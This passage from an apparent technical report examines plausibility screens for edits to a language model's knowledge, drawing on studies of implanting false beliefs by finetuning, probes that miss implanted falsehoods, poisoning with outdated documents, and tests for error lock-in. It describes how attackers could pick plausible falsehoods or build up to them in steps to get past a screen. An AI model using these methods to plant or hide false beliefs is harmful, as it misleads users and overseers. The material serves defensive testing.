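The operator can reduce the group gap by setting a lower threshold for edits about the group, but this also admits more false claims about it. Suppose the screen receives 100 true and 50 false edits about a minority. At the common threshold, it rejects 23 of the true edits and admits 20 of the false ones. At a lower threshold, it rejects only 3 true edits but admits 35 false ones. The lower threshold therefore admits 20 more true edits and 15 more false ones, which is worthwhile only if admitting a falsehood is less than about 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting a truth. Admitting a defamatory claim about a vulnerable group may well be more harmful than that.

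A new threshold can't improve the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones. Based on the scores that Ahmad and colleagues report for Llama-3B, a threshold that refuses 3% of true claims would admit about 65% of false ones in English and about 96% in Arabic. This estimate assumes that the scores of true and false claims are normally distributed with the same spread.

Ahmad and colleagues set a separate cutoff for each language, at the median score, but when the models judged a claim correctly in English, they still misjudged it in another language 15.7% of the time on average. Adjusting the models' internal activations for each language reduced this to 12.3%, so improving the score can help when changing the cutoff cannot.

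Group-specific thresholds also require the operator to decide which edits are about the group. Someone with a falsehood to plant could mention the group to get the lower threshold. Basing the threshold on coverage avoids this labelling. The operator could count the documents in a public text collection that mention both the subject and the object of the claim, and lower the threshold when there are few. Invented subjects would also appear in few documents, so edits with low counts need a source that someone can check. Coverage counts wouldn't correct for stereotypes, but the operator could replace the group named in a claim with another group and send the edit to a reviewer if the screen's result changes.

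### Abstention and local reviewers

When a model has little information about a claim, the screen can abstain and hold the edit for a person to check. This avoids many wrong refusals but can create a lot of work. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate but declined to classify 43% of the claims. A screen that abstained that often would leave reviewers over 400 of every 1,000 edits to check.

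When a screen can abstain, the gap between groups may also appear as a difference in waiting time. If a screen holds 23% of true edits about a minority and 3% of other true edits, it could have a false rejection rate of zero while facts about the minority still reach the model later. The tester should report what share of each group's true edits are held and for how long.

Forcing the model to classify every statement is a poor alternative. When Mirza and colleagues removed the "unclear" option, the models did much worse on the statements they had labeled unclear than on the others.

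The regional gap nearly closed when Coelho and colleagues gave the models the relevant news article, with accuracy between 97% and 100% in every region. Access to Wikipedia was far less useful. GPT-4o's accuracy on African statements fell from 43% to 19%, and it called many more statements unclear across all regions. Better search may not fully close the gap, since *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found that search systems tend to miss rare subjects.

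People with local knowledge can often find the document that a general search misses. A Sorbian reader could look at a copy of *Serbske Nowiny* to confirm where it is published. But such reviewers may be scarce, and in a small community they may know the people an edit concerns. They may also disagree about what is true. Requiring them to cite a source that others can check would limit favouritism, though it would also exclude facts that the community has never written down.

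## Checking whether plausible falsehoods pass

Almost any screen will reject the claim that some bees break the sound barrier. Falsehoods that the model rates as plausible are a harder test. An operator needs to know how often these pass, how entrenched they then become in the edited model, and whether anyone could find them afterwards.

### Which falsehoods take hold

Slocum and colleagues, who compared editing methods, give the most detailed picture of what happens after a false edit. They edited Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with one false fact at a time, and sorted their 24 facts into four classes.

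| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | New Zealand has a third main island between the other two. |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until they are three or four. |
| Events before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022. |
| Events after the training cutoff | 5 | The uprising against the Syrian government in December 2024 failed. |

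The results for the last class need some care because one item on the published list, the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, really happened. The list therefore doesn't show exactly which false version of that event the model learned.

Most beliefs implanted by document finetuning persisted even when the researchers told the model that its latest training was false and that it should answer from common sense. When asked to find the error in a passage about the Kansas vote, a finetuned model disputed only a minor detail and repeated that the amendment had passed. A model that had the claim only in its prompt corrected it and added that 59% of voters had rejected the amendment.

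Longer reasoning didn't help much. Slocum and colleagues edited six of the false facts into Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and pushed it to think for longer and more critically. It switched between the false version and the true one in at most about 10% of its answers, usually towards the truth on egregious claims and away from it on more plausible ones. The false facts were at least as firmly established in larger models as in smaller ones, so an operator can't count on a more capable model to reject a false edit.

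A claim's prior plausibility predicted how strongly the model believed it after editing, which is the most important result for screening. Before editing, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10. They also recorded the log-probability it gave the false answer on multiple-choice questions that included the true one. The ratings were weak predictors, but the log-probabilities had an r² near 0.6 on most measures of belief, so they accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between facts. A screen that needs a score should therefore compare the probabilities of rival answers rather than ask the model to rate a claim's plausibility.

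This log-probability is very close to the score a plausibility screen would use, so the false edits that pass are also the ones that document finetuning implants best. Many of the false edits that fail would have been implanted less firmly anyway. The screen therefore partly duplicates the model's existing resistance to them.

The relationship is probably weaker than the r² suggests. It is based on only 24 facts, and on the model's belief after the edit rather than the change in belief. The unedited model already favored many of the false post-cutoff claims, so part of the correlation reflects belief that existed before the edit.

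### Sources and warnings in the training text

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model itself gives less weight to doubtful sources during finetuning by rewriting their documents. In one version, all the people and institutions were real and well known, while in others they were invented or absent. These changes made almost no difference to how well the false facts took hold. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic.

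The model did not apply the likelihood-ratio rule on its own. If a source is worthless, the operator has to account for that before training, because the model is unlikely to discount the source afterwards.

Adding warnings to the documents did little better. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked, the models could easily identify the documents as false, but training on them still changed the models' answers. The only reliable remedy was to train the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend the claim was true. The model then went back to its old belief when those instructions were absent.

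These results also raise a problem for the advice to enter a surprising scientific finding as a report of one study. A model finetuned on "A 2026 trial reported that drug A halved the risk of stroke" might learn simply that drug A halves the risk of stroke. Slocum and colleagues tested warnings, not attributions, so this is only a possibility. The tester can check by asking the edited model both what the trial reported and whether the drug works.

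### Looking for falsehoods inside the model

If a false edit passes the screen, the operator could still try to find it by examining the model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues tried this with a linear probe, like the one that separated true from false Arabic claims. They trained their probe on general knowledge and applied it to the edited models. It classed most claims implanted by finetuning as true, and the original facts as false.

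The researchers then tested a probe under more favorable conditions. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained the probe to separate true from false, each time using 59 of these 60 subjects and testing it on the one left out. It caught most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

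The probe may have caught some of the facts because they carried traces of synthetic text. When the researchers left the implanted true facts out of its training data, the probe could rely more on these traces. It then caught more of the pre-cutoff events but still missed all the post-cutoff ones. An operator would usually do worse, because the researchers already knew which implanted facts were false and could train the probe on them.

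A probe can also mistake an unusual claim for a false one. Slocum and colleagues examined what their probe had learned using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. Some of the strongest features responded to conspiracy theories and wrong geography, as one would hope, and others to hypothetical scenarios. Two tracked what the researchers call "normalness" and pushed the probe towards classifying claims as true. One of these responded to ordinary data points and to majority social traits such as being cisgender, and the other to traditional or cautious choices.

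The likely reason is that the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" much more often than ordinary web text, so the probe could separate implanted facts from others by their tone. If used as a screen, the probe might give a low score to a true discovery because the report called it unexpected, or to a true claim because it was about a minority group. A probe therefore needs the same tests on news, science and minority-group facts as a screen that uses probabilities.

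### Editing methods with little resistance

Some editing methods don't resist implausible claims the way document finetuning does. Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, compared four methods on three older models. For each of 2,000 false facts, they recorded the negative log-probability of the new answer before and after the edit. A positive correlation between the two values means that claims that were less probable before the edit tended to remain so afterward.

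| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning of one layer | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| LoRA, which trains small added matrices | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| ROME, a mechanistic method | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| MEMIT, a mechanistic method for many edits | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

On GPT-J, the largest of the three models, a claim's prior probability explains less than 1% of the variation in how well ROME and MEMIT wrote it in. Ge and colleagues repeated the test with 198 false statements about categories, such as "a cat is a kind of plant". The correlation between prior probability and editing success was indistinguishable from zero for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, compared with 0.45 for finetuning and 0.76 for LoRA. An editor using a method like ROME or MEMIT can write in an absurd claim about as easily as a reasonable one, so a deliberate screen has to catch more of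 the absurd claims.

A high correlation can occur without strong resistance. If a method changed nothing, the probabilities before and after would be identical and the correlation would be exactly 1, so some of the finetuning figures may reflect weak edits. The measure also covers only the edited sentence, and mechanistic edits often fail to carry over to related tasks. An operator can easily repeat the measurement by recording each claim's probability before and after a sample of edits, and should add a few questions that depend on the new claim.

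### Measuring both errors on the same questions

A model, like a screen, can accept fewer falsehoods by rejecting more truths, or the reverse, so a test has to measure both errors. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured both with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places. Each model answered once from memory and once with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one.

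| Model | Kept its wrong answer despite a correct document | Gave up its right answer for a wrong document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.2% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 5.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.4% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.7% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 60.8% |

If we treat each document as an edit made through the prompt, the columns correspond roughly to a false rejection rate and a false acceptance rate. The table leaves out a third answer that the models sometimes gave. The models rejected few truths mainly because they rejected little of anything. These rates reflect the models' built-in resistance, and a deliberate screen could be much stricter.

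The models adopted a wrong value from a document less often as the value became more extreme. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved dates by up to a century, and altered names in ways that ranged from slight to comical. GPT-4o accepted Sevastopol in place of Simferopol as a man's birthplace but rejected "Simpsonsopolis". But it also accepted an Olympic skating time ten times as long as the real one. The models were more likely to adopt a document's answer when they had given their own answer a low probability.

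The right-hand column therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test. If Wu and colleagues had used more names like "Simpsonsopolis", every figure in it would have been lower, although the models would have been just as easy to mislead with "Sevastopol". A screen's false acceptance rate also depends on which falsehoods are used to test it.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, used only realistic errors. They took a value that was correct for one year, place or person and assigned it to another, for example giving California's 2016 minimum wage as the rate for 2015. They tested six open-weight models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 959 multiple-choice questions. When a text stated the false value, the models switched to it on 75.4% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. When the text gave the same value with its real date or place, which made it true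 but irrelevant, the models still switched 29.3% of the time.

Showing the models a correct passage as well reduced the first figure to 21.0%. The models chose the false value 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first, but only 3.9% when the correct one did. The 75.4% suggests that a test full of absurd errors would poorly predict results on realistic ones. It doesn't show that models have become more likely to accept falsehoods since *ClashEval*, because these falsehoods were more uniformly plausible and the models were fairly small.

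Wang and colleagues also told the models to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise. This instruction roughly halved the errors with irrelevant passages, but mostly because the models abstained far more often. Their accuracy fell even when they had the correct passage. A tester who reported only the false acceptance rate would have seen an improvement and missed the drop in accuracy.

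A deliberate screen could still improve on built-in resistance, because a model may recognise an implausible claim and use it anyway. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote text from real, altered and fictional facts about local Czech and Slovak subjects. Larger models were better at telling these apart when asked, yet their texts about altered facts scored only 0.05 points lower than those about real ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. When another model judged the texts, the difference was three to four times as large, but still small. A screen could make use of the model's ability to recognise implausible claims by asking about each claim before the edit.

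### Falsehoods that people choose because they sound right

The false acceptance rates above are averages over claims that researchers produced by a fixed procedure. People who want a model to accept a falsehood will choose one that sounds right rather than one at random, so these averages understate how often they will succeed.

Suppose a screen admits 5% of random falsehoods, and any of 50 false claims would serve someone's purpose. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real claims aren't independent, and people can't always tell which ones would pass. But the screen's usefulness depends on how often it admits the false claims people choose to submit, and that rate can be many times higher than 5%.

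Honest mistakes go through the same selection. Careful contributors remove the mistakes that look wrong to them, so the ones left in their edits mostly looked right. A rumour that spreads widely has also seemed credible to many readers. If the model rates plausibility much as these contributors and readers do, such errors will tend to pass the screen too.

A screen makes the accepted edits more reliable only if true edits pass more often than false ones. In the worst case, it makes them less reliable. In the earlier example of a mostly true stream, 800 of the 1,000 edits were true and the screen admitted 600 of those. If the false claims are well chosen and 95% of them pass, the screen also admits 190 false edits. False edits then make up 24% of the accepted edits, compared with 20% with no screen.

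This could happen with news even if nobody intended it, since a false account of a surprising event can look more plausible than the true one. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because it would reject more of the true accounts before it rejected the false ones.

A tester should therefore collect falsehoods that somebody once believed, such as errors that got through an earlier review, reports that a reputable outlet had to correct, and false edits from the operator's own log. The tester should report the false acceptance rate separately for the most plausible fifth of these falsehoods. For a channel open to the public, that rate is a better guide than the average, and the tester should compare it with the share of true edits from the same channel that pass. If the two are close, the screen can't protect that channel, and the operator has to rely on checking sources.

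### Claims that used to be true

Outdated claims are among the most plausible falsehoods because the model's training text supports them. For about 40 years, under the *Chevron* precedent, US courts deferred to federal agencies on the meaning of unclear laws. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. A model trained mostly on earlier text may give a high probability to the claim that courts still defer and a low one to the claim that they have stopped. A plausibility screen could then accept the false claim and reject the true one.

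Few people would deliberately submit an edit that restores an old rule, but an operator who imports manuals, guidelines or web pages in bulk will bring in many outdated claims. These are written in the present tense and come from sources that were reliable at the time, so checking the source's reputation won't catch them.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of this kind in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. Each item pairs an outdated document with a current one, both from official sources. They counted how often a model answered correctly from memory but gave a wrong answer after reading the outdated document.

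A Llama model lost 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model lost 37% when the prompt didn't tell them to trust the document. When the prompt told them to follow it, they lost 66% and 75%. With that instruction, four open-weight models lost the smallest share of their correct answers on software, between 17% and 35%, and the largest on medicine, where one lost 91%.

Although GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from memory, a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The open-weight models followed the matching up-to-date documents 97% to 100% of the time. As in *ClashEval*, the models were very good at accepting corrections but poor at rejecting errors.

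For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old document and changed only the date on which the question was asked, so that the document was valid in one case and out of date in the other. The models barely changed their answers. But when the prompt stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

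A plausibility score can't supply that end date, but the operator can store with each edit the date from which its claim applies and any later document that replaces it. Sorting documents by age is a weaker fix. It reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could favour the outdated document.

Reversals like these also make a good test set, on the same plan as the test with breast cancer screening ages.

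### Are plausible falsehoods the most dangerous kind?

It is tempting to conclude that plausible falsehoods are the most dangerous ones a model could learn. Whether that is true depends on three things:

expected harm = chance the model takes up the claim × chance nobody catches it in time × harm if someone acts on it

The evidence supports the first part of the argument. Document finetuning implanted plausible claims more firmly than implausible ones, and the models in *ClashEval* adopted small errors more often than extreme ones. Plausible falsehoods also seem harder to catch. The probes missed them more often, the edited models rarely identified them when asked, and warnings in the training text didn't keep the models from adopting them. There is less direct evidence about people, but a reader is surely more likely to notice an absurd answer than a slightly wrong one.

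Harm doesn't rise with plausibility in the same way, and for numbers it often falls. One question in *ClashEval* asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg. GPT-4o adopted a false figure of 45 mg from the document but not one of 300 mg. Suppose a model adopts the 45 mg figure 60% of the time and nobody catches the error in half of those cases, while it adopts the 300 mg figure 10% of the time and nobody catches the error in 5% of those cases. The chance that the error gets through is then 30% for 45 mg and 0.5% for 300 mg, so the larger error is more dangerous only if acting on it does more than 60 times as much harm. A tenfold overdose could plausibly be that much worse, so even in this example the more plausible falsehood isn't clearly the greater danger.

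For many other facts, the plausibility of a false claim is largely unrelated to the harm it could do. The false claim about children's dreams is plausible, but hardly anyone would suffer from believing it. Slocum and colleagues also implanted the claim that advisers to the US drug regulator had voted unanimously for Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, after strong trial results. This claim is plausible too, but the drug's approval was actually controversial and it was later withdrawn. Believing the claim could affect the decisions of seriously ill people.

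Plausible falsehoods are therefore the most dangerous kind only among claims that would do similar harm. The harm ratio k in the earlier threshold rule is the harm of admitting a falsehood relative to that of losing a truth. An operator who bases k on the average falsehood may overvalue the screen, because it blocks only implausible falsehoods, which are often less likely to take hold. Suppose a lost truth does one unit of harm and the average falsehood does four. In the mostly true stream, the screen blocks 80 falsehoods and loses 200 truths, so it seems to prevent 320 units of harm and cause 200. If the blocked falsehoods would have taken hold only half as often as the average one, the screen prevents just 160 units, which is less than the harm it causes.

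The calculation is more favourable for editing methods that install absurd claims easily, as ROME and MEMIT did on GPT-J. With either kind of method, the operator should decide which edits need an outside check based on the harm each could do. An edit that changes a drug dose, a legal deadline or a safety instruction needs a source that someone has verified, even if the model rates the claim as entirely plausible.

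## Checking whether repeated screening locks in the model's errors

The tests so far screen each claim only once. A model in use goes through many rounds of edits, and the same correction may arrive several times from different sources. If the screen rejects it every time for the same reason, the model keeps its error however much evidence accumulates. A single false rejection rate can't show whether this is happening, so an operator has to check for it over time.

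### Repeated reports of one claim

Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.001, and several independent sources then report it. Each source would publish such a report half the time if the claim were true and a tenth of the time if it were false. Each report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 5, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 5. The probability rises to about 0.005 after one report, 0.02 after two, 0.11 after three, 0.38 after four and 0.76 after five. If accepting a false claim does as much harm as rejecting a true one, the screen should accept the edit after the fifth report, when the probability first exceeds 0.5.

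A plausibility screen that scores claims with the unedited model assigns the claim a probability of 0.001 each time, so it rejects the fifth report and would reject the five-hundredth. Taking the source into account isn't enough if the screen applies the likelihood-ratio rule to each report alone. It would then get 0.005 every time, because a rejected edit leaves the prior unchanged.

If the evidence accumulates, the edit should pass at the smallest number of reports n for which

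prior odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ > k

where k is the harm ratio from the earlier threshold rule. With k = 1 and a prior of one in a million instead of one in a thousand, n rises only from five to nine. A very low prior therefore delays acceptance by a few reports, while discarding the earlier reports prevents it altogether. A model trained on medical literature up to 1982 could have come to accept that bacteria cause ulcers in this way, provided that the operator kept a tally of the independent studies.

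### When the reports are not independent

If five newspapers print the same agency story, the operator has only one independent report, so the probability should stay at 0.005 and the screen should reject all five.

Most real cases lie between pure copying and full independence. Suppose that each outlet after the first has a 50% chance of copying the first report and otherwise investigates for itself. Once the first report is out, a second outlet has a 75% chance of reporting the claim if it is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) and a 55% chance if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Five reports, including the first, then raise the claim's probability from 0.1% to 1.7%, rather than to the 76% that five independent reports would give. It takes 19 reports to make the claim more likely true than false.

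Twenty submissions of a claim from one contributor are no more evidence than one, and the same is true when a group agrees on a falsehood and sends it from different accounts. A rule that only counted repeats would eventually admit any falsehood that someone kept submitting. To accumulate evidence safely, the operator has to record the source of every report, including those the screen rejected. The next section covers formal operators that let evidence build up.

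### How a fixed credible set protects an error

When credibility-limited revision rejects a sentence, it leaves the belief set K unchanged and keeps no record of the attempt, so submitting the same sentence again changes nothing. The original AGM postulates don't help, because they don't specify how a revision should depend on earlier ones. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey, lists this gap among the main criticisms of AGM.

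*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* gives a condition under which the protection goes further. It links the credible set C to the revision operation:

if a is not in C and b is in C, then ¬a ∈ K ∗ b

Under this condition, an agent that finds a sentence a incredible still believes that a is false after accepting any credible sentence b. The idea is that an agent that would never accept a should never give up the belief that a is false either.

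The condition is severe when applied to a bias learned in pretraining. Let a be the true claim about the Roma's settled homes, and suppose the stereotype has put a outside the credible set. The screen then rejects a, and no single edit it accepts can remove the false belief.

A threshold on probability doesn't always satisfy this condition. In the election example, a 5% threshold rejects every named winner. To meet the condition, an agent that accepts that somebody won would also have to believe that all thirty candidates lost, which is a contradiction.

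With a threshold screen, an accepted edit can make a refused claim more probable, as news of the King's visit to a school did for the claim about the nephew's lunch. This can help the refused claim pass only if the operator scores later claims with the edited model and the edit carries over to related claims. Hase and colleagues found that edits carry over poorly. If the operator always scores with the unedited model, a refused correction can enter the model only indirectly. For example, the screen might refuse "Smith is the new minister" but accept "the minister's deputy has taken over" and "Smith was the minister's deputy". The edited model would then have to combine the two.

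Screening can also distort the data an operator later uses to retrain a model. Suppose an operator receives 100 true edits about members of a group, and 40 fit a stereotype while 60 contradict it. The screen accepts 95% of the edits that fit and half of those that don't. Of the 68 accepted edits, 38 fit the stereotype, or 56%, compared with 40% of the edits received. A model trained on the accepted edits would learn that the stereotype is right more often than not, even though every one of those edits is true.

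### Which revision methods reach the truth

Kelly, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, was surprised that nobody had asked whether the rules proposed for rational belief revision help an agent find true beliefs. He found that strict versions of the rule that an agent should change its beliefs as little as possible cause what he calls inductive amnesia. An agent that follows them can get its predictions right only by losing its record of past observations.

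Later work uses a simple model. The agent ranks a set of possible worlds by plausibility, receives an endless stream of observations and re-ranks the worlds after each one. It learns the truth if, from some point on, it puts the true world alone at the top and never changes its mind again. Researchers usually compare three ways of re-ranking:

- Conditioning deletes every world that contradicts the observation.
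- Lexicographic revision keeps all the worlds but moves every world that fits the observation above every world that doesn't.
- Minimal revision moves only the most plausible of the fitting worlds to the top.

*Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with three worlds to show how minimal revision can fail. As an illustration, suppose that a drug works only in men, only in women or in both, and that the agent hears only about successes. The agent has to start by ranking "both" last, because otherwise it could never conclude from a long run of successes in men that the drug works only in men. Now suppose the truth is "both". Minimal revision moves "only men" to the top after a success in a man and "only women" to the top after a success in a woman. It keeps switching between the two forever, and "both" stays at the bottom. Conditioning and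 lexicographic revision each reach the truth after these two reports. In conditioning, the first report rules out "only women" and the second rules out "only men".

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets, in *Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* (2019), proved that conditioning and lexicographic revision can learn everything that any method can, and that minimal revision can't. Their proof assumes that the agent receives only true observations and eventually receives all of them. When there are infinitely many possibilities, it also requires an unusual starting plausibility order, in which some sets of possibilities have no most plausible member.

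The starting order matters in finite cases too. Baccini and colleagues worked out which orders allow minimal revision to succeed. Every world must be among the most plausible explanations of at least one observation, and a further condition handles ties. If each observation has a better explanation than the true one, the agent never finds the truth. Doctors could explain the bacteria in each ulcer patient as a result of the ulcer damage, so an agent that kept only the best explanation of the latest report might never have found the right cause. Conditioning and lexicographic revision have a weaker requirement. If the agent can compare all the worlds, some finite set of true observations must together leave the true world more plausible than every other world that fits them.

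*Truth-Tracking by Belief Revision* also considers streams with a finite number of mistaken observations, each corrected by a later observation. Only lexicographic revision keeps its guarantee on these streams. Conditioning fails because a single false report can permanently delete the true world.

None of these guarantees carries over to a screened stream, because the proofs assume that every relevant truth eventually reaches the agent. A screen that always rejects certain truths violates that assumption before revision begins. It also rejects some of the corrections that lexicographic revision needs to recover from falsehoods that passed the screen.

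Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, come closest to modelling a screen. They assign each belief a stubbornness number, the number of times the agent must receive contrary information before it revises that belief. A stubbornness of 1 is ordinary revision. They prove that stubborn versions of all three methods can learn strictly less than the originals. The proof uses an agent with a stubbornness of 2 and a stream that delivers each truth exactly once, so the agent never revises anything.

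In Papadamos and Gierasimczuk's model, a stubborn agent eventually corrects its errors if the stream it learns from repeats every truth endlessly. A plausibility screen with a fixed scorer never gives way, so it behaves like an infinitely stubborn agent. Even a finitely stubborn screen could reject facts about small communities, because they may arrive only once. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk also give an example of deliberate stubbornness, in which an email service allows three password attempts and treats the user as the account's owner until the third one fails. A stubbornness number counts repeats whether or not they are independent, so persistent falsehoods can get through, as they can with any simple tally.

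### Evidence from language models

Language models show some inertia even without a screen. *AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 2,400 synthetic reasoning scenarios built around the AGM postulates and a later set of postulates for repeated revision. All seven usually accepted the new information and kept their beliefs consistent, but they changed more than the new information required and dropped unrelated beliefs.

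When they had to revise their beliefs repeatedly, the models kept using information that a later statement had withdrawn and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on a single revision but got worse faster over several. The models date from early 2025 and the scenarios are artificial, so the results may not hold for current systems. They still suggest that when an old error survives in a much-edited model, the screen isn't necessarily the cause. The edit may have passed the screen but left the old belief in place.

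A related question is whether a model's existing opinion pulls its later reasoning along. For a Bayesian, the direction of the next change of mind is unpredictable from the current belief, because a predictable change should already have happened. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a regression over many questions:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + error

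A Bayesian has M = 0 on average. If M is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, whatever the evidence. The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and whether to accept conference papers. Another model read the reasoning and scored the belief expressed at each step.

When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. At 0.037, two forecasts that start at 10% and 90% move about three percentage points further apart at each step, and this can add up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made little difference on average (0.072, against 0.075 with no instruction). In forecasting, set-ups with a larger M tended to be less accurate.

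He and colleagues studied reasoning without new outside evidence, so they didn't measure how a model responds to an incoming edit. Their results are most relevant to a screen that lets the model reason before it rates a claim. That reasoning may push a doubtful claim's rating further below the threshold, and an operator can check for this by comparing ratings made with and without it.

### When the model screens its own edits

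An operator can score each new claim with the unedited model or with the current one. With the current model, true edits can make later truths more plausible, but false edits can do the same for later falsehoods. Suppose the threshold is 5% and someone submits three claims about a drug. The screen admits the false claim that the drug's trial succeeded, and the edit takes full effect.

| Claim | Truth | Probability before the trial edit | Probability after it |
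|---|---|---|---|
| The drug's trial succeeded. | False | 30% | nearly 100% |
| The drug is now the standard treatment. | False | 2% | 6% |
| The regulator has withdrawn the drug. | True | 14% | 1% |

These figures assume that the model gives the standard-treatment claim a 6% chance if the trial succeeded and 0.3% if it failed, and gives the withdrawal a 1% chance if the trial succeeded and 20% if it failed. Accepting one falsehood has led the screen to accept a second and reject a truth. The screen would now also reject a correction of the first falsehood, because the probability the model gives to the trial having failed has dropped from 70% to almost zero. Someone who wanted the model to accept an implausible falsehood could build up to it in steps like these. The effect is strongest with editing methods that carry a claim over well to related questions, which is otherwise what an operator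 wants.

False edits may also damage a model's judgement about topics the edits don't mention. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, each finetuned on documents about a single false fact. They asked each version whether named things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities it gave to "real" and "fictional". The list paired 24 invented names, such as a mineral called orrenite, with 24 real things of the same type.

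| | Original model | Finetuned on one false fact (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "real" for real things | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Probability of "real" for invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 |
| Difference | 0.938 | 0.620 |

The finetuned models still recognised real things but accepted invented ones far more often than before. The difference fell much less for famous fictional names such as Hogwarts, from 0.992 to 0.925. The single model that Sutradhar and Roger trained to adopt whatever fact its prompt contained kept a difference of 0.842 on the invented names.

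They also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point towards, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" and "wrong". When the original model read a false fact, the count averaged 0.53. A model finetuned on one false fact averaged almost zero on that fact and 0.32 on false facts it hadn't learned. So a model edited this way can still register other falsehoods, though perhaps less strongly. Part of the drop could come from using a lens fitted to the original model.

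These results suggest that a model screening its own edits would accept a growing share of false claims, at least about things that don't exist. They don't suggest that it would begin to doubt real things it already knew. All 25 facts in the experiment were false, so it's unclear whether true edits about unfamiliar subjects have the same side effect. An operator should check this, since most new edits introduce names the model has never seen.

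Scoring every claim with the original model avoids both problems, but then true edits never help related truths pass the screen, as with the 1982 model and ulcers. A compromise is to update the scoring model occasionally, using only edits that someone has checked against a source.

### A test for lock-in

To find out whether a screen locks in a model's errors, a tester can follow a fixed set of errors through successive rounds of edits. The tester first collects, say, 200 questions that the unedited model answers wrongly and confirms the corrections with outside sources. The errors should include outdated facts, common misconceptions and stereotypes. The tester then prepares several independently worded reports of each correction and spreads them over ten or more rounds, mixed with ordinary edits and false ones.

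Three copies of the same model go through the same rounds of edits. The first has no screen, the second screens edits using the original model's scores, and the third uses its own. After each round, the tester asks all 200 questions and counts the remaining errors. The copy without a screen is needed because some errors survive even when every correction is admitted, and the editing method is responsible for those.

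One round of screening is too few to show whether the model's errors get locked in. The table below compares no screen with two hypothetical screens that each reject 75% of corrections. One always rejects the same claims, while the other's result varies at random with the wording of the report. In each round, every remaining error has a 30% chance of being sent a correction, and every admitted correction fixes its error.

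| Errors remaining out of 200 | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 140 | 34 | 6 |
| Screen with varying verdicts | 185 | 135 | 92 |
| Screen that always refuses the same claims | 185 | 158 | 151 |

The two screens look identical after one round. By the tenth, the first has only delayed the corrections, while the second has levelled off near 150 errors that further reports won't remove. Lock-in shows up as an error count that stays high and flat while the unscreened copy's count falls. But a screen with varying verdicts will also let through a falsehood that someone submits often enough, so the tester should resubmit a set of false claims in the same way and count how many have entered by each round.

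A tester who has estimates of the sources' likelihood ratios can also use the formula for n to calculate how many independent reports should be enough for each correction to pass. If the screen still refuses a correction after that many reports, the remaining error is a clear case of lock-in. Refusals before that point may be reasonable.

The order of the edits can affect the result, so the tester should repeat the run with the rounds shuffled. It also helps to record each correction's probability along with the verdict, because the probability may be rising towards the threshold even while the correction is still being rejected. Running the real-or-invented test on the self-screening copy takes only a few minutes per round and would show early on if the model's judgement is getting worse.

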